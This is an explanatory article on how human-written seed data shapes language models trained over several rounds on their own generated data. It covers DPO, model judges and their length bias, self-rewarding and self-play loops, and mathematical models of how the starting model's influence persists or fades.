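# How Long Human Seed Data Shapes a Language Model Trained on Its Own Output

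## Human seed data and training on self-generated data

Seed data are the human-written examples and human rankings used to start a training loop in which a language model produces its own training data. The model first learns from the seed data. It then writes new examples, sometimes hundreds of times as many as the seed data contained, and the next version of the model trains on them. Each cycle of generating data with the current model and training the next one on it is called a round, or an iteration in many papers. A loop may run for three rounds or ten, and the people who wrote the seed data don't need to take part after the start. How long the seed data continue to affect the model depends on the training method.

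### From pretraining to preference pairs

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. This stage, pretraining, gives the model most of its general knowledge but does not make it an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that a pretrained model continues text in the manner of its training corpus. It may therefore follow a question with a useful answer or just with more questions, as on a quiz page.

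Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, each of which pairs a human-written instruction with a human-written response. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the human response more probable given the instruction. The loss is the average of −log *p*(response | instruction), which is lowest when the model's distribution of responses matches that of the data (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*). The model therefore learns to imitate the length, tone and layout of the human responses as well as the advice in them.

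People can also teach a model by comparing responses. A preference pair is two responses to the same instruction, with one marked better than the other. These judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The older way to use them was to train a separate reward model to predict human preferences, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards, with a penalty to keep it near its starting point.

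Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without the separate reward model. The trick is algebraic. For any reward function, a formula gives the best possible model under that penalty, and one can turn the formula round to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. One awkward term remains, but it depends only on the instruction, so it cancels when both responses answer the same one. What is left is a loss that a developer can minimise directly:

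$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}} \ln \sigma\bigl(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\bigr), \qquad s(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]
$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_w$ is the preferred response (the winner), and $y_l$ is the other response (the loser). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of pairs, so the loss is an average over all of them. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. The score $s(x,y)$, in which $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, is positive if training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference, and negative if less probable. The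 number $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

At the start, the two models are identical, both scores are zero, and the loss for a pair is ln 2, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability while halving the loser's, the loss drops to about 0.63. Each update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

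The DPO formula is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the two responses or picked the winner. Training on demonstrations uses human text as the target, but a whole round of DPO on self-generated pairs can use responses that contain no human-written text.

### Models as judges

A person or a model still has to choose the best response. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, studied language models as judges. A judge can pick the better of two answers or grade a single answer. GPT-4's choices agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

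The same experiments showed that judges favoured longer answers and whichever answer came first. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list, adding no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. Newer judges can still be misled. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested them on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead. GPT-5.1 chose correctly in 54% of them on average, which is close to chance, and in 75% when it had a written rubric.

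### Three kinds of loop

In self-instruction, a model is given a few examples and generates similar instructions and responses. Simple filters remove duplicates and malformed items, and the rest are used as training demonstrations in place of human-written ones. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used this method in *SELF-INSTRUCT* to expand 175 human-written tasks into about 52,000 instructions.

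In self-rewarding training, the model scores its own responses and then trains to prefer the ones it scored higher. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses seed data that contains both demonstrations and worked examples of judging, so people supply a standard as well as a style. Because the same model writes and judges the responses, every round of training also changes how it judges.

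Self-play covers two different methods. In one, a model competes with an earlier copy of itself. Chen and colleagues train the model to prefer the human response to an instruction over the earlier copy's response, which reuses the human seed data in every round. In the other, a model sets itself problems and solves them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model invent coding tasks and checked the answers with a code executor, a program that runs the code. This loop has no human-written seed of tasks and answers.

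### One instruction, one round

A seed dataset might include a volunteer's two-sentence explanation of how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, along with some responses that people have ranked. A model fine-tuned on this seed then begins a round of self-rewarding training. It receives a few seed instructions as a prompt and writes a new one, such as "How do I stop a door hinge from squeaking?" It then writes four responses to the new instruction and scores each out of five.

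| Response | Score | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences: take out the hinge pin, oil it, put it back | 3.5 | None |
| The same advice as a seven-step list, with a greeting and closing tips | 4.5 | Winner |
| A suggestion to call a carpenter | 2 | None |
| Advice to sand the edge of the door | 1 | Loser |

The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair. Training with DPO on thousands of these pairs produces the next model, which writes and judges the material for the following round.

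The pair correctly prefers oil to sandpaper, but it also prefers a long list to a short paragraph, and it doesn't show which difference led to the higher score. The correct, brief answer, which is most like the volunteer's, is left out of the data. No one chose to favour lists, but if the judge favours them on many instructions, the next model will write more of them, and the next judge will score a batch in which lists are already common. The volunteer's work still has some influence, because a household question in the seed prompted a household question in the loop, and the seed helped teach the model what counts as an answer.

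### Why people run such loops

Developers train models on self-generated data to save money. Human instruction data are expensive and tend to repeat familiar kinds of task, as Wang, Kordi and colleagues found when they set out to replace them. Prices have risen with the expertise that developers want. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate to attorneys for teaching and grading models. Mercor, a company that places such professionals with AI labs, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. These figures come from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Around two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the contractors. Such spending explains the appeal of a training loop that needs people only once,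 but it also suggests that these loops have not yet removed the need for people.

The other reason is that human data may limit how capable a model can become. Yuan and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited to the level of human performance, and that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that a system more capable than people might learn little from problems set by people. Both arguments are about future systems beyond human level, and neither shows that a model's own feedback is better than human feedback before then. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *J-Zero* that a frozen judge can also limit a model, because it can push the model only towards distinctions the judge can already draw.

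### Pretraining, seed and judge

The seed, the pretrained model and the judge are equally plausible sources of any behavior a model shows after several rounds.

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. Its dataset had only 1,000 prompts and responses. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the idea by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can call the model. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to adapt a model to strong performance. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes.

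In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. In their experiments, a handful of examples were enough to set a model's style, but its scores in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising with more examples. The influence of human seed data therefore probably depends on the behaviour. Style seems easy to set with human examples, and for the same reason it may be easy to overwrite in later rounds of training on the model's own output.

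Yu and colleagues came close to separating the effects of pretraining from those of seed data. They had models write 1,000 questions under each of several conditions, some with no seed and some with examples from the 175 SELF-INSTRUCT tasks. Without a seed, different models produced markedly different sets of questions, which suggests that pretraining influenced them. Adding seed examples moved the questions closer to the human-written pool under all four methods of supplying them. The models were not retrained on their output, so the result applies to the start of a loop and does not show what happens in later rounds.

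The judge is the source of human influence that people most often overlook. The judge in *J-Zero* starts as a published reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, although the paper describes its method as learning from zero data and the loop begins without human tasks or answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained that series on 26 million preference pairs, selected through a process that combined human checking with machine labels guided by human ones. Human preferences therefore enter the loop through the judge. Even Zhao and colleagues' code executor, which doesn't model human preferences, determines which outputs are kept by passing programs that run and answers that match.

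### What it means for the seed to matter

The question is how much of the model's behaviour would differ, after several rounds of training without fresh human data, if the seed had been different. Fresh human data means anything written or labelled by people that was not in the original seed.

To test whether the seed still influences style in the hinge example, we can replace the terse volunteer with one who loves long lists, keep the pretrained model and the rest of the procedure the same, and run both loops for four rounds. If the two final models answer in the same style, the seed no longer influences style, even if that style resembles one volunteer's. If their styles differ, the seed still has an influence, even if neither model sounds like its volunteer. Resemblance is a poor guide because pretraining alone can lead a model to behave like its seed. The result can also depend on which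 behaviour we compare: two models might agree on layout but differ in the subjects they cover or in what they score highly. A formal measure requires more care but is based on the same comparison.

Few studies have made the comparison. Yu and colleagues observe that existing self-play systems treat the seed as a fixed starting point and do not analyse how its properties carry through the training loop. Researchers do report that, over successive rounds, gains level off, output becomes less varied, answers get longer and the style becomes unlike the seed's. These changes may mean that the seed's influence is fading, but each could have another cause.

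Gains may stall because the judge can no longer tell better answers from worse ones. When Chu and colleagues kept training the judge alongside the model, the model improved well past the point where it had stopped under a frozen judge. Variety can shrink because a model that trains on its own samples mostly sees outputs it already considered probable, which could happen with any seed. Longer answers may come from a judge's bias toward length, which *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds varies between model families. On style, the scoring instructions in Yuan and colleagues' loop reserve a point for answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", regardless of who wrote the seed.

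## How the seed enters each round

Human seed data can affect the fourth round of a loop in two ways. Inherited influence reaches the round only through the previous model's weights or outputs, as when a volunteer's answer shapes the first model and the effect passes through the second and third to the fourth. Re-supplied influence occurs when the training code reads the seed file again in round four and uses the volunteer's answer as an example or a target.

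We can test whether a loop re-supplies the seed by considering what would happen if the seed file were swapped for a different one, while the previous model and all the text generated so far stayed the same. If the next round could turn out differently, the loop is re-supplying the seed. If not, any remaining influence from the seed is inherited. Re-supplied influence can be as direct in round fifty as in round one because, unlike inherited influence, it doesn't have to survive being passed from model to model.

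### Six routes

| Route | What enters the round | Type of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The previous model, which descends from one trained on the seed | Inherited |
| Examples shown when a model writes new instructions | Seed tasks, generated tasks or a mixture | Re-supplied for seed tasks, inherited for generated ones |
| The "better" answer in a preference pair | A human response from the seed | Re-supplied |
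| The judge | A standard learned from human rankings | Inherited if the current model is the judge, re-supplied if a frozen judge trained on the seed does the scoring |
| The reference model that limits each update | An earlier model | Inherited if it is the previous round's model, re-supplied if it is always the model first trained on the seed |
| Replay of old data | Training examples from earlier rounds | Re-supplied for seed examples, inherited for generated ones |

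The reference model supplies no text, so its role is easy to overlook. If each round of DPO uses the latest model as its reference, the small changes allowed in each round can add up to a large one. Keeping the first fine-tuned model as the reference pulls each new model back towards the seed.

Replay can also reduce the number of steps between the human data and the training data. A response that the first model wrote is only one step from the human data, even if it is in the training set for round five.

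### Seed examples in the prompt

Wang and colleagues used their seed data thousands of times but trained on the results only once. They and their labmates wrote the 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked instance. To get new instructions, they showed GPT-3 eight existing ones at a time, six from the human-written tasks and two that the model had generated earlier, which were included for variety.

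The later steps also used seed tasks. GPT-3's prompt contained 31 seed instructions when it labeled new tasks as classification or non-classification, and a fixed set of seed tasks when it wrote inputs and answers. A filter then rejected any instruction that overlapped too closely with one already in the pool, which included the seed tasks. The overlap score was based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share.

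GPT-3's weights did not change while the pool grew to 52,445 generated instructions. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on the finished set. Although they describe the process as iterative, it included only one round of training, so the seed did not pass through a series of models.

The six-in-eight rule matters more as the pool grows. Suppose that Wang and colleagues had instead drawn all eight examples at random from the whole pool, giving every instruction the same chance:

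| Generated instructions in the pool | Human share with uniform sampling | Human share with the six-in-eight rule |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | 50% | 75% |
| 1,575 | 10% | 75% |
| 17,325 | 1% | 75% |
| 52,445 | 0.3% | 75% |

With uniform sampling, the human share would have fallen to 10% when the pool was only 3% of the way to its final size. By the end, only about one prompt in 38 would have included a human task. Under the actual rule, every prompt contained six human tasks. A given seed task appeared in roughly one prompt in 29, while a given generated task, near the end, appeared in about one in 26,000.

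The share of human examples also depends on the size of the seed. With 3,200 seed prompts and 7,000 generated ones, uniform sampling would still draw about 31% of the examples from the seed.

These percentages measure exposure, which is only part of influence. Under uniform sampling, the seed would still indirectly influence the other 99.7% of examples, because they derive from earlier examples generated from human tasks. A prompt that is three-quarters human also doesn't produce text that is three-quarters human. Wang and colleagues found that many generated instructions shared little wording with any seed task, although their filter had removed the closest matches. Yu and colleagues' experiments with and without a seed showed that the examples do have an effect.

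### A seed that leaves the training pairs but not the prompts

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and took their seed from Open Assistant, a dataset of human-written conversations. They selected 3,200 opening exchanges in English as demonstrations, each given the top rank by human raters.

Yuan and colleagues used another 1,630 examples to train the model to judge responses. Open Assistant contained human rankings of responses but no scores or written reasons, so they used a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations to write a justification and a score for each response. They kept the examples whose scores agreed with the human rankings. They also discarded some of the examples with a score of 4, the most common score, because the model had given it to so many responses.

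Training on both sets produced $M_1$. For each new instruction, $M_1$ wrote and scored four responses, as in the hinge example, but it scored each response three times and averaged the scores. The best and worst responses formed a pair unless their scores tied. DPO on the resulting 3,964 pairs turned $M_1$ into $M_2$. $M_2$ then produced 6,942 pairs, and DPO on those turned it into $M_3$.

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the training of $M_1$ on human data, so the model went through only two rounds of training on its own output. None of the 10,906 pairs used a human demonstration as a response, so the seed affected how the model answered and scored only through $M_1$'s earlier training.

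The seed directly influenced the subjects of the instructions in both rounds. In the main runs, a fixed Llama 2-Chat 70B, rather than the model being trained, wrote the instructions after being shown six seed prompts and two generated ones, the same mixture that Wang and colleagues had used. Yuan and colleagues prepared the pool of instructions in advance to save time. $M_2$ therefore could not have filled the next round with one narrow subject, even if its own output had become heavily skewed toward it.

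Llama 2-Chat also added human influence from outside the seed, because Meta had tuned it with more than a million human annotations. Claude 2, another outside model, helped decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, it compared the trained model's latest answers with its previous ones on 253 validation examples.

Yuan and colleagues checked whether their own models could replace Llama 2-Chat as the source of new instructions. They gave $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ 30 prompts containing seed examples, and manual inspection found that all three models wrote new instructions in every case. However, $M_2$ and $M_3$ had developed a tendency to write a few instructions, add a separator and begin answering them, so their output might need cleaning up before use. The test suggests that the models could have supplied their own instructions, at least when prompted with human examples. Because it involved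 no training, it doesn't show what would have happened to the instructions' subjects if each model had been trained on instructions written by the previous one.

Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without the seed's 1,630 judging examples, starting from the demonstrations alone. The resulting judge often failed to give scores in the required format, and the scores it did give tended to be 4. Because so many scores were tied or unusable, the same number of new instructions yielded only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. Both versions of the loop improved on the fine-tuned starting model, but the one with judging examples improved more, and its lead grew in the second round.

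This is one of the few direct comparisons between loops with different seeds, and the gap between the models widened. The judging examples entered only at the start, so their later effect must have passed through the weights and the pairs. But their effect may have come more from the quantity of data than from any human standard in it, since a loop with seven times as many pairs in its first round has an obvious advantage. Two rounds are also too few to tell whether the gap would have closed.

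### The same winner in every round

In SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), Chen and colleagues train a model to prefer seed responses over those generated by its earlier copy. The seed response is always labeled as the preferred one, so the loop needs no judge.

Chen and colleagues used 50,000 instructions, which gave 50,000 pairs in the first round. Each of the next three rounds had 100,000 pairs because it combined new synthetic responses with those from the previous round. Every round made two passes through the data, so each dataset response was the preferred response 14 times on average. The recipe contains three of the routes: seed responses return as targets, generated responses return through replay, and the previous round's model becomes the reference model.

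The loss has the same form as DPO, with a parameter $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Chen and colleagues show that if each round finds the best possible solution, and the model is able to represent it, then

$$
p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}
$$

Here $p_t(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving response $y$ to instruction $x$ at the start of the round, $p_{t+1}$ is the same probability after training, and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the probability of that response in the seed. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to one. Training raises the probability of responses more common in the seed than in the model and lowers the probability of those less common. A larger $\lambda$ makes the change in each round smaller.

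For example, suppose an instruction has only two possible answers, one short and one long. If the seed gives the short answer 80% of the time, the model gives it 20% of the time, and $\lambda$ is 2, the model will give the short answer 50% of the time after one round, 67% after two and 74% after three. A different model that began at 95% would fall to 90%, 86% and 83%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 75 percentage points to 9 in three rounds. The starting model's influence fades as the seed pulls both models towards 80%.

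A loop built this way cannot show how long the seed's influence would last on its own, because the seed is present in every round. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed human target limits what the model can achieve. Yuan and colleagues also see a practical drawback in needing a human response for every instruction.

Chen and colleagues describe the winning responses as human, but those in their experiments came from UltraChat200k, a selection from about 1.4 million dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. Their results show what happens when a loop keeps returning to a fixed set of answers, but they are weaker evidence about human writing in particular.

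### Loops with little or no task seed

Some recent loops start without a set of human tasks. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes two copies of one pretrained model. In each round, one copy, the Challenger, writes 8,000 mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, attempts each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct. A question enters the Solver's training set if three to seven of the ten attempts match that label.

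The Challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which half of the Solver's attempts give its most common answer. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that give that answer, the basic reward is $1 - 2\,|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. The reward is 1 for five matches out of ten and 0.2 for nine out of ten. A penalty for similar questions in the same batch discourages the Challenger from repeating a type of question that scores well.

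None of this uses a human question or answer, but people wrote the Challenger's prompt. It describes the model as an expert setter of competition problems and lists eight fields, from prealgebra to calculus. Its instructions are to write questions that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve and to avoid textbook clichés. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) and *R-Diverse* (2026) both give their question writers the original prompt.

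Such a prompt contains no examples or rankings, so it isn't seed data in the usual sense, but it is human writing that is reused unchanged in every round. If the Challenger still writes competition problems after several rounds, the prompt is a simpler explanation than a lasting memory in the weights.

Zhao and colleagues came even closer to an empty seed in *Absolute Zero*. They supplied one triplet, made up of a program that returns its input unchanged, a sample input and the matching output. They say the model could have started without it. The pretrained model first wrote an initial stock of such triplets with its weights fixed. During training, it then set and solved three kinds of task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a known output, and writing a program from examples of its behaviour.

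When the model writes a task of the first two kinds, its prompt contains six earlier triplets and a request to write something different. The code draws the triplets uniformly from a growing store and reserves no places for human material. Under the same sampling rule, the SELF-INSTRUCT prompts would have been 0.3% human. Even if the one supplied program remained in the store, it would soon appear in few prompts.

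Zhao and colleagues also left out the penalty for moving away from a reference model. When a batch has too few valid new tasks, the loop reuses old ones, which the model also wrote. Of the loops described here, this one has the fewest ways for a human example to re-enter training.

People still shaped it through rules that apply at every step. They wrote the prompts, chose the three kinds of task, barred programs from using certain Python modules and decided which difficulty to reward. The setter earns nothing for a task if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise it earns one minus the solver's success rate, so a task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75.

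*Dr. Zero* (2026) trains one model to write questions and another to answer them using a search tool, without human-written training questions or answers. The search results can bring human writing into each round, even though it isn't in a seed file.

### What "no new human data" leaves open

A developer can truthfully say that a loop uses no new human data even if it reuses the old data in every round. Chen and colleagues reuse the same responses instead of collecting more annotations. Yuan and colleagues train later models only on self-made pairs, but the instructions in those pairs come from a model that was exposed to the seed. Other developers openly add human data again. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), for example, adds a small, fixed set of human examples, called anchor data, to a loop based on R-Zero.

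So when a model from one of these loops still resembles its seed, the resemblance may not be inherited at all. The loops with almost no seed have hardly any human examples whose influence could fade. None of these published results therefore shows how quickly inherited influence disappears.

The recipe of Yuan and colleagues could come close with a few changes. After training $M_1$, the developers would remove the seed file and the fixed Llama 2-Chat. Each model would write its own instructions from prompts containing only generated examples, and the loop would run for many more than two rounds. Even the 30-prompt test did not meet these conditions, since every prompt in it contained examples from the seed.

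## What the mathematics predicts about forgetting the starting point

A mathematical model can follow the gap between two language models for any number of rounds when they start from different seeds that are never used again. The published loops have not run this experiment. According to a recent theorem about self-rewarding training, the influence of the starting model fades exponentially. But a few lines of algebra, starting from the same paper's training rule, show that a small difference between two seeds can grow in every round. These results are compatible because the theorem is about how confident a model is, while the algebra is about which answers it gives. Older mathematical models of random sampling and of learning lead to two more answers.

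### A theorem about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, asked how a model that grades itself can improve from a weak start. They describe the starting model by its policy condition number, "policy" being the reinforcement-learning term for a model's rule for choosing responses. For each instruction, take the response that the model is most likely to give and divide one by its probability. The condition number is the average over instructions:

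$$
\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]
$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds, $y_t^*(x)$ is its most likely response to instruction $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over instructions. The condition number is 1 if the model always gives the same response to a given instruction, and 2 if it gives its most likely response half the time. Long responses make the number very large. If a response has 131 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about one in a million.

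A model with a high condition number rarely produces its favourite response, so a limited sample contains little information about it. Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can then fail no matter which algorithm is used. In the hardest cases, the new model gives its favourite response at most half the time on a share of instructions that is at least of the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, where $n$ is the number of response pairs in the round.

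Repeated rounds are supposed to remove the problem. The proof shows that the condition number after a round is at most a constant plus a multiple of the square root of the previous one, and a square root shrinks large numbers quickly. From this, Fu and colleagues derive

$$
\kappa_T \le U + q^T(\kappa_0 - U), \qquad q \approx \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}
$$

after $T$ rounds. $U$ is the level at which the bound settles, roughly $1/c$ when $n$ is large. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the loop gives to its own favourite response, over all instructions. The starting model appears only in the second term, which shrinks by the factor $q$ each round. It becomes negligible once $T$ reaches about $\ln(c\kappa_0)/\ln(1+\sqrt{nc})$.

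Suppose each round has 4,000 pairs, close to the 3,964 in Yuan and colleagues' first round of self-generated pairs, $c$ is 0.1 and $\kappa_0$ is a million. Then $\sqrt{nc}$ is 20 and $q$ is 1/21. The starting term falls from 1,000,000 to about 48,000, then 2,300, 108 and 5. It is below $U$, which is about 10, by the fourth round, and the formula for the number of rounds gives 3.8. This is only a rough guide because the bounds omit constants and logarithms, but it looks encouraging for anyone starting from a weak seed.

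The example is impossible under the printed definition of $c$. Fu and colleagues take the minimum over all rounds from 0 to $T$, which includes the starting model. If that model gives its most likely response a probability of at least 0.1 on every instruction, then $\kappa_0$ can't be more than 10. In general, $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, so the starting term can never dominate the bound, and the formula gives a round count of zero or less. If $\kappa_0$ is a million, then $c$ must be a millionth or less. That puts $q$ at 0.94 or more and raises the settled level to at least a million, so the bound guarantees no improvement.

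The natural fix is to take the minimum over later rounds only. The example then makes sense, but the key lemma in the appendix still assumes that every possible response has a probability of at least $c$. With $c$ at 0.1, an instruction could have no more than ten possible responses. The proof needs this floor only for the favourite response. Even then, a floor of 0.1 from round one onwards means that $\kappa_1$ is at most 10 after a single round, wherever the loop started, while the theorem's bound for that round is about 48,000. Fu and colleagues therefore assume the rapid forgetting, and the exponential decay they derive is weaker than that assumption.

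The rate is also optimistic, because the simplified $q$ in the appendix omits a factor of $\ln(n|\Pi|/\rho)/(\gamma\delta)$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models, $\rho$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite response and its nearest rival, and $\delta$ is how far a response's probability may fall below 1. If that factor were 200, $q$ would be about a half, and the starting term in the example would take 17 rounds to fall below 10.

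A better proof could fix all of this and still not settle whether the seed matters, because the condition number measures how probable the most likely response is, not its content. If one loop ends with a model that gives a two-sentence answer to the squeaky-hinge question 90% of the time, and another ends with a model that gives one particular seven-step list 90% of the time, both have a condition number of 1.11 on that question, so the measure can't distinguish them.

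### The favourite stays the favourite

Fu and colleagues use the model's own log-probability as the reward, so a response scores well if the current model was already likely to give it. Their setup has no equivalent of the written scoring instructions and marks out of five in Yuan and colleagues' loop.

For one instruction, the next model is the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$
\sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi_t(y) \;-\; b\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}
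$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, and $b$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't bring any gain, so $\ln\pi_t(y) - b\ln[\pi(y)/\pi_t(y)]$ must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

$$
\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{a}, \qquad a = 1+\frac{1}{b}
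$$

Each round raises every probability to the power $a$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Since $b$ is positive, $a$ is greater than 1, so each round spreads the probabilities apart but keeps them in order. The most likely response after round one is therefore still the most likely after round fifty.

Suppose $a$ is 2 and an instruction has three possible responses. With one seed, the model gives response A 42% of the time, B 38% and C 20%. With the other seed, it gives A 38% of the time, B 42% and C 20%.

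| Round | A, B, C from the first seed | A, B, C from the second seed | Gap in A's share, in percentage points | Condition number, both loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42%, 38%, 20% | 38%, 42%, 20% | 4 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 49%, 40%, 11% | 40%, 49%, 11% | 9 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 58%, 39%, 3% | 39%, 58%, 3% | 19 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 69%, 31%, 0.2% | 31%, 69%, 0.2% | 38 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 96%, 4%, 0% | 4%, 96%, 0% | 92 | 1.04 |

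The condition number falls towards 1 at the same rate in both loops, but a four-point difference between the seeds grows to 92 points. After five rounds, the two models almost always give different answers, only because their seeds differed.

Different seeds can still lead to the same answer. If one seed gives A 60% and the other gives it 70%, with B taking the rest, both loops end at A. The gap between them grows from 10 points to 15 in the first round, falls to 13 and then 4 in the next two, and keeps shrinking. Under this rule, a seed has a lasting influence only if it changes which answer is most likely. A seed may well have little effect where pretraining already made one answer much more likely than the rest, and a large, permanent effect on close calls.

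However, the rule applies to exact responses, and a style includes many of them. Suppose a model answers with a list 60% of the time, split evenly between six wordings, and with one fixed short sentence the other 40%. The sentence is the single most likely response, so with $a = 2$ its share rises to 73% after one round and 98% after two. Lists become rare, despite starting as the majority, because their probability was divided among six wordings. Two seeds that teach a model to use lists equally often could therefore lead to different styles if one volunteer varied the wording more.

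Fu and colleagues use the symbol $\beta$ in two opposite senses, which makes the size of $a$ unclear. In the main text's objective, $1/\beta$ multiplies the penalty, so $a$ equals $1+\beta$. In the appendix, $\beta$ multiplies it, so $a$ equals $1+1/\beta$. Both give 2 when $\beta$ is 1, but the theorem requires $\beta$ to be no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 4,000 pairs that limit is about 0.016, which makes $a$ either 1.016, which hardly changes the model, or about 64. The proof depends on the appendix's version. With a power of 64, a single exact round would turn 42%, 38% and 20% into 99.8%, 0.2% and practically nothing. The theorem's conditions for the model to lose its early uncertainty therefore also lock in its early favourite.

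Real training is less exact because a finite sample can put a close rival ahead by chance, and the loop would then reinforce it. The choice of reward matters even more. If a frozen judge gave each response the same score in every round, each round would multiply the odds of A against B by the same amount in both loops. Both loops would then converge on A if the judge scored it clearly higher than B, closing the gap between the seeds, but they would keep the odds set by their seeds if the judge scored A and B equally.

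### What sampling does by chance

A loop can also change with no reward and no judge, because each model learns from a finite sample of the last one's output. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed the simplest case in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*. For one context (the text so far), their model stores the share of the time that each token comes next. Each round draws $n$ tokens according to those shares, and each token's share of the sample becomes its new share. The same arithmetic applies to whole answers in place of tokens.

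If the model gives answer A 42% of the time, a sample of 100 answers might contain 45 As or 39. The next model learns its share of A from that sample alone. The sampling errors are unbiased, so the expected share of A stays at 42% in every later round. In any single run, however, the shares drift, and an answer whose share reaches zero can't return, so eventually only one answer remains.

Variety, measured as the chance that two random answers from the model differ, falls on average by a fixed fraction per round:

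$$
V_t = V_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}
$$

Seddik and colleagues state the result in terms of $1-V_t$, the chance that two answers match. With 100 samples per round, variety halves in about 69 rounds, and with 4,000 it takes nearly 2,800. The time until only one answer is left is at least of the order of $n$ rounds and at most of the order of $n^2$, and their simulations put it close to the lower figure. Over the three or four rounds of a typical loop, this drift would be tiny for a habit that appears in thousands of answers. It could be large for an instruction that the model answers only four times, as in Yuan and colleagues' rounds. Three rounds at that sample size would remove 58% of the variety if the model treated the instruction as a separate case. In practice, training on one instruction also affects a language model's answers to similar ones, so the effective sample size lies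 between these two cases.

The seed's effect here differs from both earlier cases. Each answer's chance of being the last one left equals its starting share. If one seed gives A 42% and the other gives it 38%, then 42% of loops from the first seed and 38% of loops from the second will end with A. The gap stays at four points, but only as an average over many runs. A single finished model always gives the same answer, so that answer is almost no evidence of which seed the model came from. Detecting the gap reliably would take more than 2,000 complete runs from each seed.

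Mixing the original human data back in limits the drift, but the seed is then present again in every round.

### An experiment with true and false expressions

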